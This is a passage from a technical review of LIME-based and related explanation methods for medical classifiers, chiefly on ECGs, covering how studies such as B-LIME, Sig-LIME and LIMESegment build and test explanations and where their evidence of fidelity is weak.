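Clinicians read the shapes of these waves and the time between them. *Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the signs specified in clinical guidelines. A long PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, indicates atrioventricular block. A shift in the ST segment, the nearly flat stretch before the T wave, indicates ischaemia, which is poor blood supply to the heart muscle. A wide QRS complex with a particular shape indicates a bundle branch block.

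A single point of the signal has no such meaning. The MIT-BIH arrhythmia database, which several of these studies use, has 360 points per second, so neighbouring points are less than three milliseconds apart and have almost equal values. Researchers call this link between neighbours temporal dependence. If LIME treats a heartbeat as a table row, it samples each point independently and turns the smooth curve into a jagged line that no heart produces.

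Luo, Taleban and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explainable AI for ECG-Based Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, found that point-by-point explanations were also too detailed to read. Atrial fibrillation is a disorder in which P waves disappear and beats come at irregular intervals. A 30-second recording sampled at 300 points per second has 9,000 points, and LIME highlighted hundreds of them separately. Luo and colleagues therefore added up the LIME values between each R peak and the next, and coloured each interval red for atrial fibrillation or blue for a normal rhythm.

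One score per beat is easier to read, but it favours long intervals. An interval of 1.2 seconds has 360 points to add up and one of 0.6 seconds has 180, so the longer one gets twice the score if every point matters equally. Dividing by the number of points would correct this. Luo and colleagues found no P waves in the highest-scoring beats of recordings with atrial fibrillation and took this as support for the method, but atrial fibrillation removes the P wave from every beat, so beats picked at random would have looked the same.

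### B-LIME: whole beats instead of altered points

*B-LIME* (Abdullah, Zahid and colleagues, 2023) preserves temporal dependence by keeping each heartbeat whole. The software finds the QRS complexes in a recording and cuts out a window around each peak, which was 180 points, or half a second, long in their test. It then draws beats at random, allowing repeats (bootstrapping), and the classifier labels each one. A random forest of 100 decision trees replaces LIME's linear surrogate and learns to predict those labels from the 180 points. The software then marks each point on the heartbeat in a shade of red that shows its importance to the forest.

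Bootstrapping creates no new beats. Each sample is an exact copy of a beat in the recording, although Abdullah and colleagues describe the samples as similar but not identical to the original data. One half-hour recording in the database gave them 2,271 beats. If ten of these were abnormal, 1,000 draws would include about four abnormal beats. If the classifier labelled every beat normal, the forest could not learn what separates normal beats from abnormal ones.

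The samples also need not be close to the beat that B-LIME is explaining. The published pseudocode calculates each sample's distance from that beat and passes it to the trees, but has no kernel to turn distances into weights. Using the distances directly as weights would give the least similar beats the most influence. Without weighting, every beat in a recording would get the same explanation, apart from random variation.

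*Assessing the Impact of Downsampled ECGs and Alternative Loss Functions*, a 2025 study of 12-lead ECGs, moved even further from a local explanation. For each of 30 diagnostic classes, it fitted one LIME model to 1,000 ECGs with the label and 1,000 without it, then applied that model to other ECGs. This may describe what separates the classes in general, but it can't show how the classifier behaves near one patient's ECG.

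### Is a highlighted QRS complex good evidence?

Abdullah and colleagues tested B-LIME on recordings from the MIT-BIH database, using lead II, one of the standard ECG views of the heart. Their network sorted beats into normal, supraventricular (early beats from above the lower chambers), ventricular (from the lower chambers) and fusion (a mix of a normal and a ventricular beat). B-LIME usually marked points 75 to 110, around the R peak, while LIME marked scattered areas. The researchers preferred B-LIME because doctors use the QRS complex, which includes the R peak, to diagnose arrhythmias.

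That argument relies on plausibility. The network classified 99% of the test beats correctly, so its labels were almost the same as the cardiologists'. A forest trained on the network's labels learns what distinguishes the types of beat in the recording. Another network with 99% accuracy would produce nearly the same heatmap, even if one network relied on the QRS complex and the other on the P wave.

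A map can also mark the QRS complex simply because the signal is tallest there. Gumpfer and colleagues included a baseline that ignored the classifier and used the signal's height as the explanation. For right bundle branch block, this baseline put 60.7% of its weight in the QRS region specified by guidelines, compared with 31.9% for random weights. Several of the 13 gradient-based methods they tested also followed the signal's height. One gave only 4.6% of its weight to the ST segment when explaining predictions of ischaemia. They didn't test LIME or B-LIME, but their results make a highlighted QRS complex weak evidence that any method shows what the classifier used.

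Abdullah and colleagues divided the beats at random, so the same patients' beats could appear in both the training and test data. Neves, Folgado and colleagues used the same database in *Interpretable Heartbeat Classification using Local Model-Agnostic Explanations on ECGs* (2021) but tested their network on patients it had not been trained on. The table compares the networks' F1 scores, which combine the share of a type's beats that the network detects with the share of those detections that are correct.

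| Type of beat | B-LIME's network, split by beat | Neves and colleagues, split by patient |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99% | 89.8% |
| Supraventricular | 88% | 39.7% |
| Ventricular | 97% | 73.5% |
| Fusion | 78% | 14.8% |

The networks and training procedures differed, so the split may not account for the whole gap. Still, a network can learn the shape of an individual patient's heartbeat, and an explanation from a test like B-LIME's could reflect that shape instead of the arrhythmia.

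### What the significance test measured

*B-LIME* also reports an analysis of variance (a test of whether group averages differ) with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁴. The test's degrees of freedom imply 360 values, which is consistent with one weight per point from each method. The sums of squares then imply that the two averages differed by about 0.0046.

Most of that difference probably comes from how the two methods define their weights. Forest importances in the standard software are never negative and add up to 1, so 180 of them average 1/180, or 0.0056, for any heartbeat and any classifier. LIME's coefficients can be positive or negative, so they partly cancel out. The test would therefore give a similar result even if the forest had learned from random labels.

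Forest importances also don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the classifier's output. If a wide QRS complex raised the output for a ventricular beat and a clear P wave lowered it, LIME would give the QRS complex a positive coefficient and the P wave a negative one, but B-LIME would colour both red. A clinician could then take the P wave as evidence for the diagnosis, even though it lowered the classifier's output.

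### Sig-LIME: small changes to one beat

In *Sig-Lime*, Abdullah, Zahid and colleagues (2024) kept the random forest and the heatmap, but added noise to segments of the beat being explained instead of drawing other beats. They report an F statistic of 0.0 and a p-value of 1 between repeated runs, which they interpret as no variation. The average distance between the samples and the original beat was 0.49, compared with 17.24 for LIME.

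The stability result may follow from the arithmetic again. Suppose the test compared the averages of the forest importances in each run, as the one for B-LIME seems to have done. In this invented example, the two runs name different main reasons:

| Run | P wave | QRS complex | T wave | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The averages are equal, so F is 0 and p is 1, even though the explanations disagree completely. Sig-LIME may well be stable, but a Jaccard distance or a correlation between the heatmaps would be better evidence of stability.

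Abdullah and colleagues present the smaller distance as better local fidelity, but it measures how closely the samples resemble the original beat, not how well the surrogate matches the classifier. As with GLIME at a narrow kernel width, samples that barely differ from the original may not show what the classifier responds to.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) measured realism and fidelity separately on tabular census data. An anomaly detector flagged 35.9% of ordinary LIME's samples as unusual, compared with 4.2% of samples that kept the columns' values together and 4.8% of samples whose values were shuffled. The surrogates fitted to the shuffled and unshuffled samples matched the classifier almost equally well, but they ranked different features first in 20.4% of cases. Realistic samples and a good fit were therefore not enough to determine the top feature. Ordinary LIME did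 worse on both measures, but its samples also differed in scale, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of realism.

### Adding the slope of the signal

Neves and colleagues divided each heartbeat into windows of 24 points, or 67 milliseconds, and made 1,000 copies of it with random windows altered. They tried replacing windows with zeros or with an average from the training data, and adding noise to them. As in LIME, a linear surrogate then gave each window a coefficient.

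Their main idea was to add the signal's derivative, its slope at each point. A point on the way up to the R peak can have the same voltage as one on the way down, but the slopes have opposite signs. The derivative therefore carries information about a point's neighbours. They joined the derivative to the original signal and trained new classifiers on the combination.

This changes the classifier as well as the explanation, and a hospital would have to accept a less accurate classifier to get these explanations. The neural network's F1 score for separating normal from abnormal beats fell from 90.3% to 73.2%. With four types of beat, the average score fell from 86.1% to 76.7%.

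Neves and colleagues compared LIME's top window with shapelets, short stretches of signal that best distinguish one class from another. A classifier based on shapelets is easy to interpret because it measures how closely a beat matches each one. For the neural network with four types of beat, the average Jaccard index between the window and the shapelets rose from 0.10 to 0.88 when they added the derivative. Random weights scored 0.11. But they acknowledge that the shapelet model is a different classifier with its own errors. The index may have risen because the network began to use the same parts of the beat as the shapelet model, not because LIME became better at explaining the network.

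To test whether the order of the points mattered, they reversed the points in the top window and measured how far the classifier's F1 score fell. Falls are in percentage points, with the result for random windows in brackets. The nearest-neighbour classifier labels a beat from the five most similar training beats.

| Classifier | Types of beat | Signal only | With derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 2 | −2.5 (−1.1) | 31.8 (3.8) |
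| Nearest neighbour | 4 | −2.9 (−1.4) | 26.6 (3.3) |
| Neural network | 2 | 1.7 (1.6) | −1.7 (−0.6) |
| Neural network | 4 | 35.7 (5.0) | 19.7 (1.1) |

The derivative clearly made the nearest-neighbour classifier sensitive to order. For the neural network, it made no useful difference with two types of beat and reduced the fall with four types. The results therefore don't support using the derivative as a general remedy, least of all for neural networks, which most need explaining.

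Their other tests give better support to LIME itself. Replacing LIME's top window with zeros lowered the four-type network's score by 32.3 points on the signal alone, compared with 3.6 points for a random window. The surrogate matched the network's predicted classes more accurately than its probabilities. For the two-type network, with the average as the replacement, the surrogate had an F1 score of 98.9% for the classes but an R² of only 0.59 for the probabilities.

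LIME also helped Neves and colleagues find out why the network had labelled some supraventricular beats as normal. It marked the QRS complex in both the correctly and incorrectly classified beats, but the peak came slightly earlier in the correctly classified ones. When they shifted the misclassified beats, the network got them right. This experiment, not LIME alone, showed that the peak's position mattered. They also tried the explanations on three ECG readers.

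### LIMESegment and TS-MULE: where to cut

In *LIMESegment*, Sivill and Flach (2022) looked for realistic replacements, a better measure of closeness, and segments that follow the signal's structure. A University of Würzburg lecture explains the method using one heartbeat as an example.

The segmentation step, NNSegment, slides a short window along the signal and finds each window's best match among all the others. It marks a possible boundary where adjacent windows have different best matches. It also compares the ratio of mean to spread on either side of that boundary, and stops when it has the number of segments the user asked for.

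To hide a segment, LIMESegment breaks the signal into frequencies over short stretches of time, finds a frequency that persists and fills the segment with it. This avoids the sudden jump that a block of zeros can create. It then weights the altered copies by dynamic time warping, which measures the distance between two signals after stretching them in time to line them up. For example, the signals 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 have the same spike one step apart. Their straight-line distance is 1.41, but their warping distance is 0.

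Warping helps compare beats at different heart rates, but it can also hide differences that matter for diagnosis. For example, a beat with a long PR interval may differ from a normal one mainly in its timing, which this distance largely ignores. Sivill and Flach report that LIMESegment outperformed earlier versions of LIME on various time-series tasks. According to the lecture, the method has no theoretical analysis, and its results depend heavily on the segmentation and sampling.

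*TS-MULE* (Schlegel, Vo and colleagues, 2021) adapts LIME for models that forecast future values. It offers six ways to divide a signal into segments. One uses the matrix profile, which records how far each stretch is from its closest match elsewhere in the signal, and places boundaries where that distance changes sharply. Another sorts the values into horizontal bands and starts a new segment whenever the signal enters a different band. On an ECG, this second method would probably separate the R peak from the baseline but could break the peak's steep sides into many tiny pieces.

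Schlegel and colleagues tested TS-MULE on air pollution and road traffic data, not medical data. Equal windows worked well on inputs of 24 points, while the matrix-profile slopes did better on inputs of 72. For one of the three traffic models, none of the new segmentations seemed to work.

Later work suggests that elaborate segmentation often has little benefit. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight segmentation algorithms, including NNSegment, on five datasets. The number of segments mattered more than the algorithm, and segments of equal length usually did as well as or better than the alternatives. The study used SHAP, and its data included eye-movement signals but no ECGs. Cutting an ECG at the edges of its waves could still be useful, because a cardiologist can interpret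 "P wave" more easily than "points 49 to 72". *ShapeX* (2025) similarly uses characteristic shapes learned from the data as segments and scores them with Shapley values.

The choice of explanation method also matters when researchers compare classifiers. *Foundation models for generalizable electrocardiogram interpretation* (2025) used LIME to see which parts of an ECG two large models relied on. But *Signal or noise?* (2026) compared 12 explanation methods on 873,710 averaged heartbeats and found little agreement, so two explanation maps can differ because of the method rather than the models.

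### Missing waves and long intervals

Replacing segments with zeros can't reveal that a classifier relied on the absence of a feature. Suppose a classifier returns 0.90 for atrial fibrillation because there is no P wave. LIME replaces the stretch before the QRS complex with zeros, but that stretch was already almost flat, so the output stays near 0.90 and the segment gets a coefficient near zero. In a healthy patient, the same replacement removes a real P wave, so LIME can show the wave as evidence against atrial fibrillation.

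The replacement values can also affect the prediction themselves. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) warns that a classifier may have learned to associate a value such as zero with one class. In their inversion test, Neves and colleagues subtracted each point in a window from the beat's highest value, which turns a flat baseline into a plateau as tall as the R peak. With the derivative added, inverting a random window lowered the four-type network's score by 56.7 points, while inverting LIME's top window lowered it by 27.3. The artificial plateau may have disturbed the network more than the loss of the important wave did.

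One solution is to run LIME on measurements of the ECG, because covering a segment doesn't change how long an interval lasts. *An Interpretable Hand-Crafted Feature-Based Model for Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (2021) attributed a prediction to irregular intervals between beats and a high heart rate, which was possible because its classifier took such measurements as input. *Explainable Federated Learning for Multi-Class Heart Disease Diagnosis via ECG Fiducial Features* (2025) used the height of the P wave and R peak, the QRS complex, and the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave.

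These explanations use terms that clinicians know, and Mehari, Sundar and colleagues have compared LIME's ranking of such features with cardiologists' rules. But the approach has the same problems as tabular LIME. The QT interval normally shortens as the heart speeds up, and LIME ignores this because it samples each feature independently. The approach also can't explain a network that takes the raw signal as input.

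*UniCoMTE* (2025) gives counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change in an ECG for the classifier to classify it differently. For ECGs classified as abnormal, it had to change an average of 2.93 segments, each from one lead. For comparison, the paper shows LIME's explanation of a misclassified ECG, which lists the ten most influential features. A few changed segments are easier to inspect than such a list, but a cardiologist would still have to judge whether the altered ECG was realistic.

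### Brain signals, wearables and intensive care

An EEG (electroencephalogram) records the brain's electrical activity from many electrodes, and much of the information is in its frequencies. *A deep hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-BiGRU architecture with explainability for mild cognitive impairment detection using EEG* (2026) applied LIME to two EEG segments and lists "Fp2_bin23 ≤ −2.81" among the main reasons for a healthy classification. Fp2 is an electrode on the right side of the forehead, but a neurologist could not interpret the rest without a key to the bins and units.

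Other studies have used features that are easier to locate. *Exploring brain lobe-specific insights in an explainable framework for EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (2025) converted the signals into spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency over time, and then used the image version of LIME. Each superpixel therefore covered a range of times and frequencies. A grey patch on a spectrogram also represents some level of brain activity, so the choice of fill matters as it does on an X-ray.

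*High-gamma and beta bursts in the left supramarginal gyrus can differentiate verbal memory states and performance* (2025) altered random segments across electrodes and frequency bands. For its best-performing participant, it marked the 20% of segments with the largest coefficients. This rule always marks a fifth of the signal, even if the surrogate fits badly or only one segment matters.

Wearable devices add the problem of correlated sensors. The review *Explainable Human Activity Recognition* (2026) describes versions of LIME that use stretches of time, sensor windows or frequency components as features. It reports that explanations can vary when motion sensors are correlated, and describes the same problem with EEG channels. Two sensors in one watch respond to the same arm movement, so a surrogate model may give weight to either. Treating them as one feature would probably make the explanation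 more stable, but it would no longer show which sensor the classifier used.

Intensive-care records change more slowly than an ECG, but their values are also related over time. With the hourly features in the S-LIME sepsis test, LIME could create a sample in which a patient's heart rate rises for one hour and returns to normal the next. Grouping the hours into six-hour blocks would cut the 600 features to 100 and avoid many of these jumps. However, the explanation could then no longer show which hour mattered, such as the hour when a patient's blood pressure suddenly fell.

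## How can an explanation be tested without asking a clinician?

Researchers can test an explanation on a computer by measuring how well the surrogate fits the model, removing the features identified as important, repeating the run, comparing the explanation with one from another method, or checking it against medical knowledge. Only the first two tests measure fidelity directly. Checking an explanation against medical knowledge measures plausibility, even when a program calculates the score.

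### Surrogate fit

R² is the usual measure of fit. Shah, ten Teije and Volders (2025), in *Can We Trust Explanation!*, also give a formula for the average percentage error:

error = average of |f(z) − g(z)| / f(z)

Here f(z) is the classifier's output for a sample and g(z) is the surrogate's. If the surrogate is off by 0.02, the error is 2.5% for an output of 0.80 but 100% for an output of 0.02, so explanations of rare outcomes look worse than they are. Similarly, even tiny errors produce a low R² when the classifier's output hardly varies between samples.

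Shah and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP on 60,000 synthetic breast cancer records from a Dutch cancer organisation. They trained a random forest to predict surgery and four other treatments, including whether each of those four came before or after surgery. The classes were very uneven (39,145 patients had no chemotherapy and only 734 had it both before and after surgery), so they added artificial patients to balance them. The forest's accuracy ranged from 76.4% for radiotherapy to 94.7% for hormonal therapy.

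On ten randomly chosen patients, SHAP fitted the forest better than LIME overall. LIME's fit was notably poor for chemotherapy and radiotherapy but similar to SHAP's for targeted therapy. Both methods did well on surgery, where the only answers are yes and no. Ten patients are too few to rank the methods in general. A larger test would still measure fit only on the samples used to calculate it, which may include impossible records.

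### Removing the named features

A removal test hides the features in the order the explanation ranks them and records how far the classifier's output falls. If the explanation is right about what matters, the output should fall early. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall over all K steps:

AOPC = (1/K) × Σ [f(x) − f(x with the top k features removed)]

In the first section's example, the sepsis classifier's output was 0.80 for a patient with high lactate and low blood pressure. Suppose the record also has a temperature reading, which the classifier ignores. The table shows the output after each removal for three possible rankings.

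| Ranking | One removed | Two removed | Three removed | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, blood pressure, temperature | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Blood pressure, lactate, temperature | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Temperature, blood pressure, lactate | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

In the first row, the falls from 0.80 are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.60, which average 0.57. An AOPC is hard to interpret without the score expected from a random ranking. Here the average over all six rankings is 0.44, so a score of 0.50 is only a little better than chance.

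Removal tests can also give a correct explanation a low score. Suppose a classifier returns 0.80 if either urea or creatinine is high and 0.20 if neither is. For a patient with both high, removing creatinine leaves the output at 0.80, because high urea is enough to keep it there. If the explanation ranked creatinine first, a test that removed only the top feature would wrongly make creatinine look irrelevant.

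Removal tests, like LIME, also depend on the replacement value, so a large fall in the model's output may come from the replacement rather than from the loss of the feature. In the 2026 lymph-node study, Costa da Silva replaced the top-ranked pixels with the image's average value, but LIME's explanations had been fitted to copies with black patches. The fill colour alone could raise or lower a method's result in such a test.

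### Overlap with pathologists' outlines

Costa da Silva also compared the maps with tumour outlines drawn by pathologists and trained students, using intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the Jaccard index applied to areas, or the shared area divided by the total area marked. The table gives the AOPC averaged over three networks and the IoU for the most accurate network.

| Method | AOPC | IoU with outlines |
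|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| LIME, three segmentations averaged | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| LIME, squaregrid | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.38 |

SHAP did best on the removal test and Grad-CAM++ on the overlap test, so the best method depends on the test used. The overlap statistics are hard to reconcile, because Costa da Silva found no significant difference between Grad-CAM++ and SHAP (p = 0.12), yet the 95% confidence intervals for their averages, 0.515–0.525 and 0.453–0.467, are far apart.

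The overlap figures should also be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If a tumour fills half an image and a map marks a random half, the expected IoU is about 0.33. If the tumour fills the whole image, marking any half gives 0.50. Pathologists also do not agree perfectly with each other, so even an ideal map would score below 1.

Across methods and networks, overlap rose with the network's classification performance (rank correlation 0.81). Costa da Silva takes this as indirect evidence that the networks had learned real signs of disease. But there were only three networks, and a shortcut inside the tumour, such as the colour of the stain, would produce the same pattern.

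### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared saliency maps with radiologists on ten findings, including fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and lung lesions. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group outlined the same findings to provide a human benchmark. The researchers did not test LIME, but one of their seven methods, occlusion, also works by covering parts of the image.

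They measured IoU and the hit rate, which is how often the map's strongest point lies inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its IoU was on average 26.6% below the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% below. The gap in IoU was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%, and generally larger for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was 56.1% higher than the radiologists'.

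The networks detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But Grad-CAM located them poorly, with an IoU of only 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.357. A network may need only the tip of a tube to recognise it, and a correct map of the tip would have a low IoU with an outline of the whole tube. That can't fully explain the result, because the map's strongest point was outside the device in almost two-thirds of cases.

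Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that poor overlap may come from either the network or the saliency method. If a network detects pneumonia from a hospital's mark in the corner of the X-ray, a perfectly faithful map will highlight the mark and score zero. A less faithful map that happened to highlight the lungs would score higher.

Both this benchmark and the lymph-node study measured overlap only for findings that the networks had correctly detected. This keeps classification errors from lowering the scores, but it leaves out false alarms, where a clinician would most need an explanation to reveal the mistake.

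Later scores can be much higher. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), Grad-CAM had an average IoU of 0.72 and a hit rate of 0.91 on 912 CT images. That study covered one disease and used CT scans rather than chest X-rays, so the higher scores can't be attributed to better explanations.

### Comparing rankings with medical rules

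Researchers can make a similar comparison for tabular data using written rules. Shah and colleagues scored their explanations against the Dutch breast cancer guideline, and SHAP generally scored higher than LIME. A feature earned a point if the guideline rated it highly and the explanation gave it a positive weight, or if the guideline rated it low and the weight was zero. This formula never gives a point to a feature of medium importance, or to an important feature with a negative weight, even though a negative weight can be correct when, for example, a small tumour is a good reason against chemotherapy.

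*ECG Feature Importance Rankings* (Mehari, Sundar and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 ranking methods with cardiologists' rules for three conditions. The researchers used 117 measurements from each ECG and trained classifiers to distinguish one condition at a time from healthy hearts. The rules come from a German ECG textbook and use one measurement (the PR interval) for first-degree atrioventricular block, seven for right bundle branch block and 14 for left bundle branch block. For LIME and SHAP, the researchers ranked features by the average size of their scores across all test patients, so the study tests overall rankings rather than the explanation of any one ECG.

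All 20 methods ranked the PR interval first for atrioventricular block. This was an easy case because no other measurement was closely correlated with that interval. For the other two conditions, Mehari and colleagues scored each method's top five features. A feature from the rules earns five points in first place, four in second, and so on down to one in fifth. The score is the total as a percentage of the maximum, 15. A list with such features in first, second and fourth place scores (5 + 4 + 2)/15, or 73%.

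The figures in brackets also count features that correlate strongly with those in the rules.

| Classifier | Right block, LIME | Right block, SHAP | Left block, LIME | Left block, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82 | 72 | 33 (92) | 33 (94) |
| Boosted trees | 38 | 67 | 45 (61) | 33 (93) |
| Logistic regression | 82 | 80 | 22 (66) | 33 (75) |
| Neural network | 28 | 81 | 2 (66) | 15 (71) |

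A random list would score about 6 for right bundle branch block and 12 for left, or 36 when correlated features count. Mehari and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP generally agree well with cardiologists. That is fair for the random forest, but on the neural network LIME scored only 28 for right bundle branch block, while SHAP scored 81. The network classified every test ECG for that condition correctly, so poor accuracy can't explain LIME's low score.

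A chi-square test, which checks whether each measurement is statistically related to the diagnosis and uses no classifier, scored 87 for the right block and 33 (100) for the left. A method can therefore match the cardiologists' rules without containing any information about what a classifier does, so a high score here is evidence of plausibility, not fidelity.

The study included a control that does not depend on the rules. For each condition, the researchers picked the two measurements that were worst on their own at telling patients from healthy people, then checked where each method ranked them. For right bundle branch block, LIME ranked them between 109th and 114th out of 117 with every classifier. A method based on shuffling one column at a time ranked one of them first for the neural network. Such a measurement could still matter in combination with others, but a high rank is a reason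 to investigate.

The rankings also depended on the task and how the researchers prepared the data. In a companion study, classifiers had to distinguish all three conditions and healthy hearts from one another, and the researchers did not put the measurements on a common scale. LIME and SHAP scored zero in that study for right bundle branch block with logistic regression, although the same combination had given one of their best results in the two-class study.

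### Is the T wave an error, a shortcut or a real sign?

For left bundle branch block, 12 of the 20 methods ranked the shape of the T wave in lead I among their top five features, and ten ranked its shape in lead V6 there too. The cardiologists' rules for this condition mention only the QRS complex. In lead I, 99% of healthy people had a single upright T wave, while 96% of patients with the block had one that was inverted or began with a downward part.

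This association is present in the data. The T wave's shape in lead I alone separated the two groups with an area under the ROC curve of 0.97, without any classifier. The explanation methods' estimates of how much the classifiers used T-wave shape could still be wrong. T-wave shape was strongly correlated with QRS duration (−0.82), and LIME's samples break that correlation by combining a wide QRS complex with an upright T wave. The T wave's high rank may therefore partly reflect how the classifiers extrapolated to ECGs that rarely occur.

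The T wave could also be a shortcut that works only because the task was easy. The classifiers had to separate left bundle branch block from healthy hearts, and an inverted T wave is almost enough to do that. But in lead I, nearly half of the patients with atrioventricular block also had an abnormal T wave. When classifiers in the companion study had to tell the conditions apart, T-wave shape was no longer among the five most common top features for left bundle branch block.

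There is also a physiological reason to regard the inverted T wave as a real sign of the block. When the left ventricle activates late, the heart muscle also recovers in an abnormal order, which commonly inverts the T wave in these leads. Mehari and colleagues point out that textbooks may list enough criteria to diagnose a condition rather than every change it causes. The inverted T wave could be a real effect of the block even if it is a poor way to diagnose it.

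The comparison with the rules can't distinguish these possibilities, because the T wave counts as a mismatch in all three. A researcher could change only the T wave in a set of ECGs to see whether the classifier responds. Testing the classifier on patients with inverted T waves but a normal QRS complex would then show whether this response leads to wrong diagnoses.

### Repeated runs and different patients

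Stability tests need no medical reference, but they are easy to pass for the wrong reasons. Shah and colleagues generated five explanations for each of their ten patients and each treatment, then averaged the share of the top five features that each pair of runs had in common. SHAP was more stable than LIME. For tree-based models, however, an exact version of SHAP uses no random sampling, so, like DLIME, it is automatically perfectly stable.

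*Interpretability in healthcare* (Elshawi, Sherif and colleagues, 2019) compared LIME, SHAP and Anchors on several kinds of healthcare data. Anchors explains a prediction with an if-then rule whose conditions are usually enough to keep the prediction the same. LIME scored lowest on identity, which requires identical cases to get identical explanations, and highest on separability, which requires different cases to get different ones.

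Random noise alone could produce both results. A program that listed features at random would fail the identity test because the same patient would get a new list each time. It would still do very well on separability because two patients would seldom get the same list. LIME's high separability score is therefore not good evidence that LIME captures real differences between patients.

SHAP was the fastest of the three on average, but its speed depends on the version and the classifier. In Alalawi's 2026 hepatitis C study, the exact version for trees took at most 0.37 seconds to explain 50 cases. The general version took 102 seconds for the same cases with a support vector machine, or about two seconds per case, while LIME took 0.07.

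### How often do LIME and SHAP agree?

Alalawi trained five classifiers on data from 615 people to distinguish healthy blood donors from patients with hepatitis, fibrosis or cirrhosis. Alalawi then counted how many of SHAP's top five features were also in LIME's top five for each classifier and class. The overlap ranged from one to four features.

| Classifier | Average overlap, out of 5 |
|---|---|
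| Logistic regression | 2.50 |
| Support vector machine | 3.00 |
| XGBoost | 3.50 |
| LightGBM | 3.75 |
| Random forest | 4.00 |

Two random lists of five features, drawn from the same 12, share 2.08 features on average. They share at least three about 31% of the time and at least four about 5% of the time. Agreement was therefore close to chance for logistic regression and clearly above chance for the random forest.

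The two lists also measured different things. SHAP's list averaged over 50 patients and all four classes, so each classifier had a single SHAP list covering every stage of disease. LIME's list came from one typical patient in each class. Some disagreement was inevitable even if both methods were perfectly accurate.

Alalawi considers the agreement on cholinesterase, an enzyme made by the liver, the clearest result. Cholinesterase was in SHAP's top five for all five classifiers and in LIME's top five for cirrhosis with the three tree-based classifiers. Low cholinesterase is a known sign of advanced liver damage, so the finding is plausible. But LIME gave it a negative weight in all three cases. With the software's default ranges, this means the patient's own cholinesterase level counted against cirrhosis. If the ranges were switched off, it would mean only that a higher level lowers the predicted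 risk, as a hepatologist would expect. The overlap count ignores whether a weight is positive or negative, so it would be the same under both readings.

The study also compared SHAP's rankings across classifiers. The rankings for the three tree-based models agreed closely, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.96, but their correlations with the rankings for the other two classifiers were only 0.52 to 0.64. Alalawi argues that an explanation deserves clinical trust only if it stays similar when the model changes. Agreement across models is a reasonable test of whether a blood marker matters in the disease, but a poor test of an explanation, because faithful explanations of two classifiers should differ if the classifiers rely on different markers.

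The rare classes are another reason for doubt. Only 30 people had cirrhosis. Six of them were in the test set, and four of the five classifiers missed two of those six. Alalawi also cites a 2025 study by Rai's group, which found that LIME and SHAP both became less consistent on UK lung cancer records as class sizes became more uneven.

### Agreement based on the same unrealistic samples

KernelSHAP, the general version of SHAP, learns from altered copies of the patient's data, as LIME does. Shah and colleagues explain that it fills in the removed features with values drawn without regard to the features it keeps. Like LIME, it can therefore pair a low haemoglobin with a normal haematocrit.

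In this invented example, a classifier predicts whether a patient will need a transfusion. The first and last rows describe real kinds of patient, and the two in between describe kinds that hardly ever occur.

| Haemoglobin | Haematocrit | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Low | Normal | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Normal | Low | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Normal | Normal | 0.10 | 0.10 |

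For classifier A, LIME gives haematocrit a coefficient of 0.50 and haemoglobin zero. SHAP gives the same values if the baseline is a patient with two normal results. For classifier B, both methods attribute the prediction entirely to haemoglobin. Yet the two classifiers make the same prediction for every realistic patient. The two methods' explanations match for each classifier, but they depend entirely on how the classifier treats records that almost never occur.

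Checking for this agreement can reveal programming errors or sampling noise, because either would probably make the two methods differ. It can't reveal a weakness they share, and Alalawi cites work by Salih's group showing that correlated features distort both. Similar samples don't guarantee agreement either. In the hepatitis C study, Alalawi used KernelSHAP for logistic regression and the support vector machine, and the explanations for those two models overlapped least with LIME's.

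Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods work in different ways. In the lymph-node study, Grad-CAM++ used the network's internal derivatives, while LIME used altered images. Costa da Silva used the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two marked areas, to measure how well the methods' maps matched. The highest coefficient was 0.71, between Grad-CAM++ and the averaged LIME maps, and the lowest was 0.52, between Grad-CAM and squaregrid. If two maps each mark a random half of an image, their expected Dice coefficient is about 0.50, so the lowest figure could be close to chance.

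When at least two of three methods mark the same region, Costa da Silva suggests showing it to pathologists as a "high-confidence attribution zone". Such a region is less likely to result from one method's quirks. It could still be the wrong region for diagnosing the patient, because all the methods explain the same network.

The marked area also depends on the threshold researchers choose for counting a pixel as important. A 2026 study of embryo images, *Investigating discrepancies in accuracy, agreement and interpretability for single-frame embryo classification tasks*, compared LIME's positive superpixels with every part of the Grad-CAM map coloured from red to cyan. A narrower colour range would have changed the overlap, even though the two explanations stayed the same.

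### Missing code and weak comparisons

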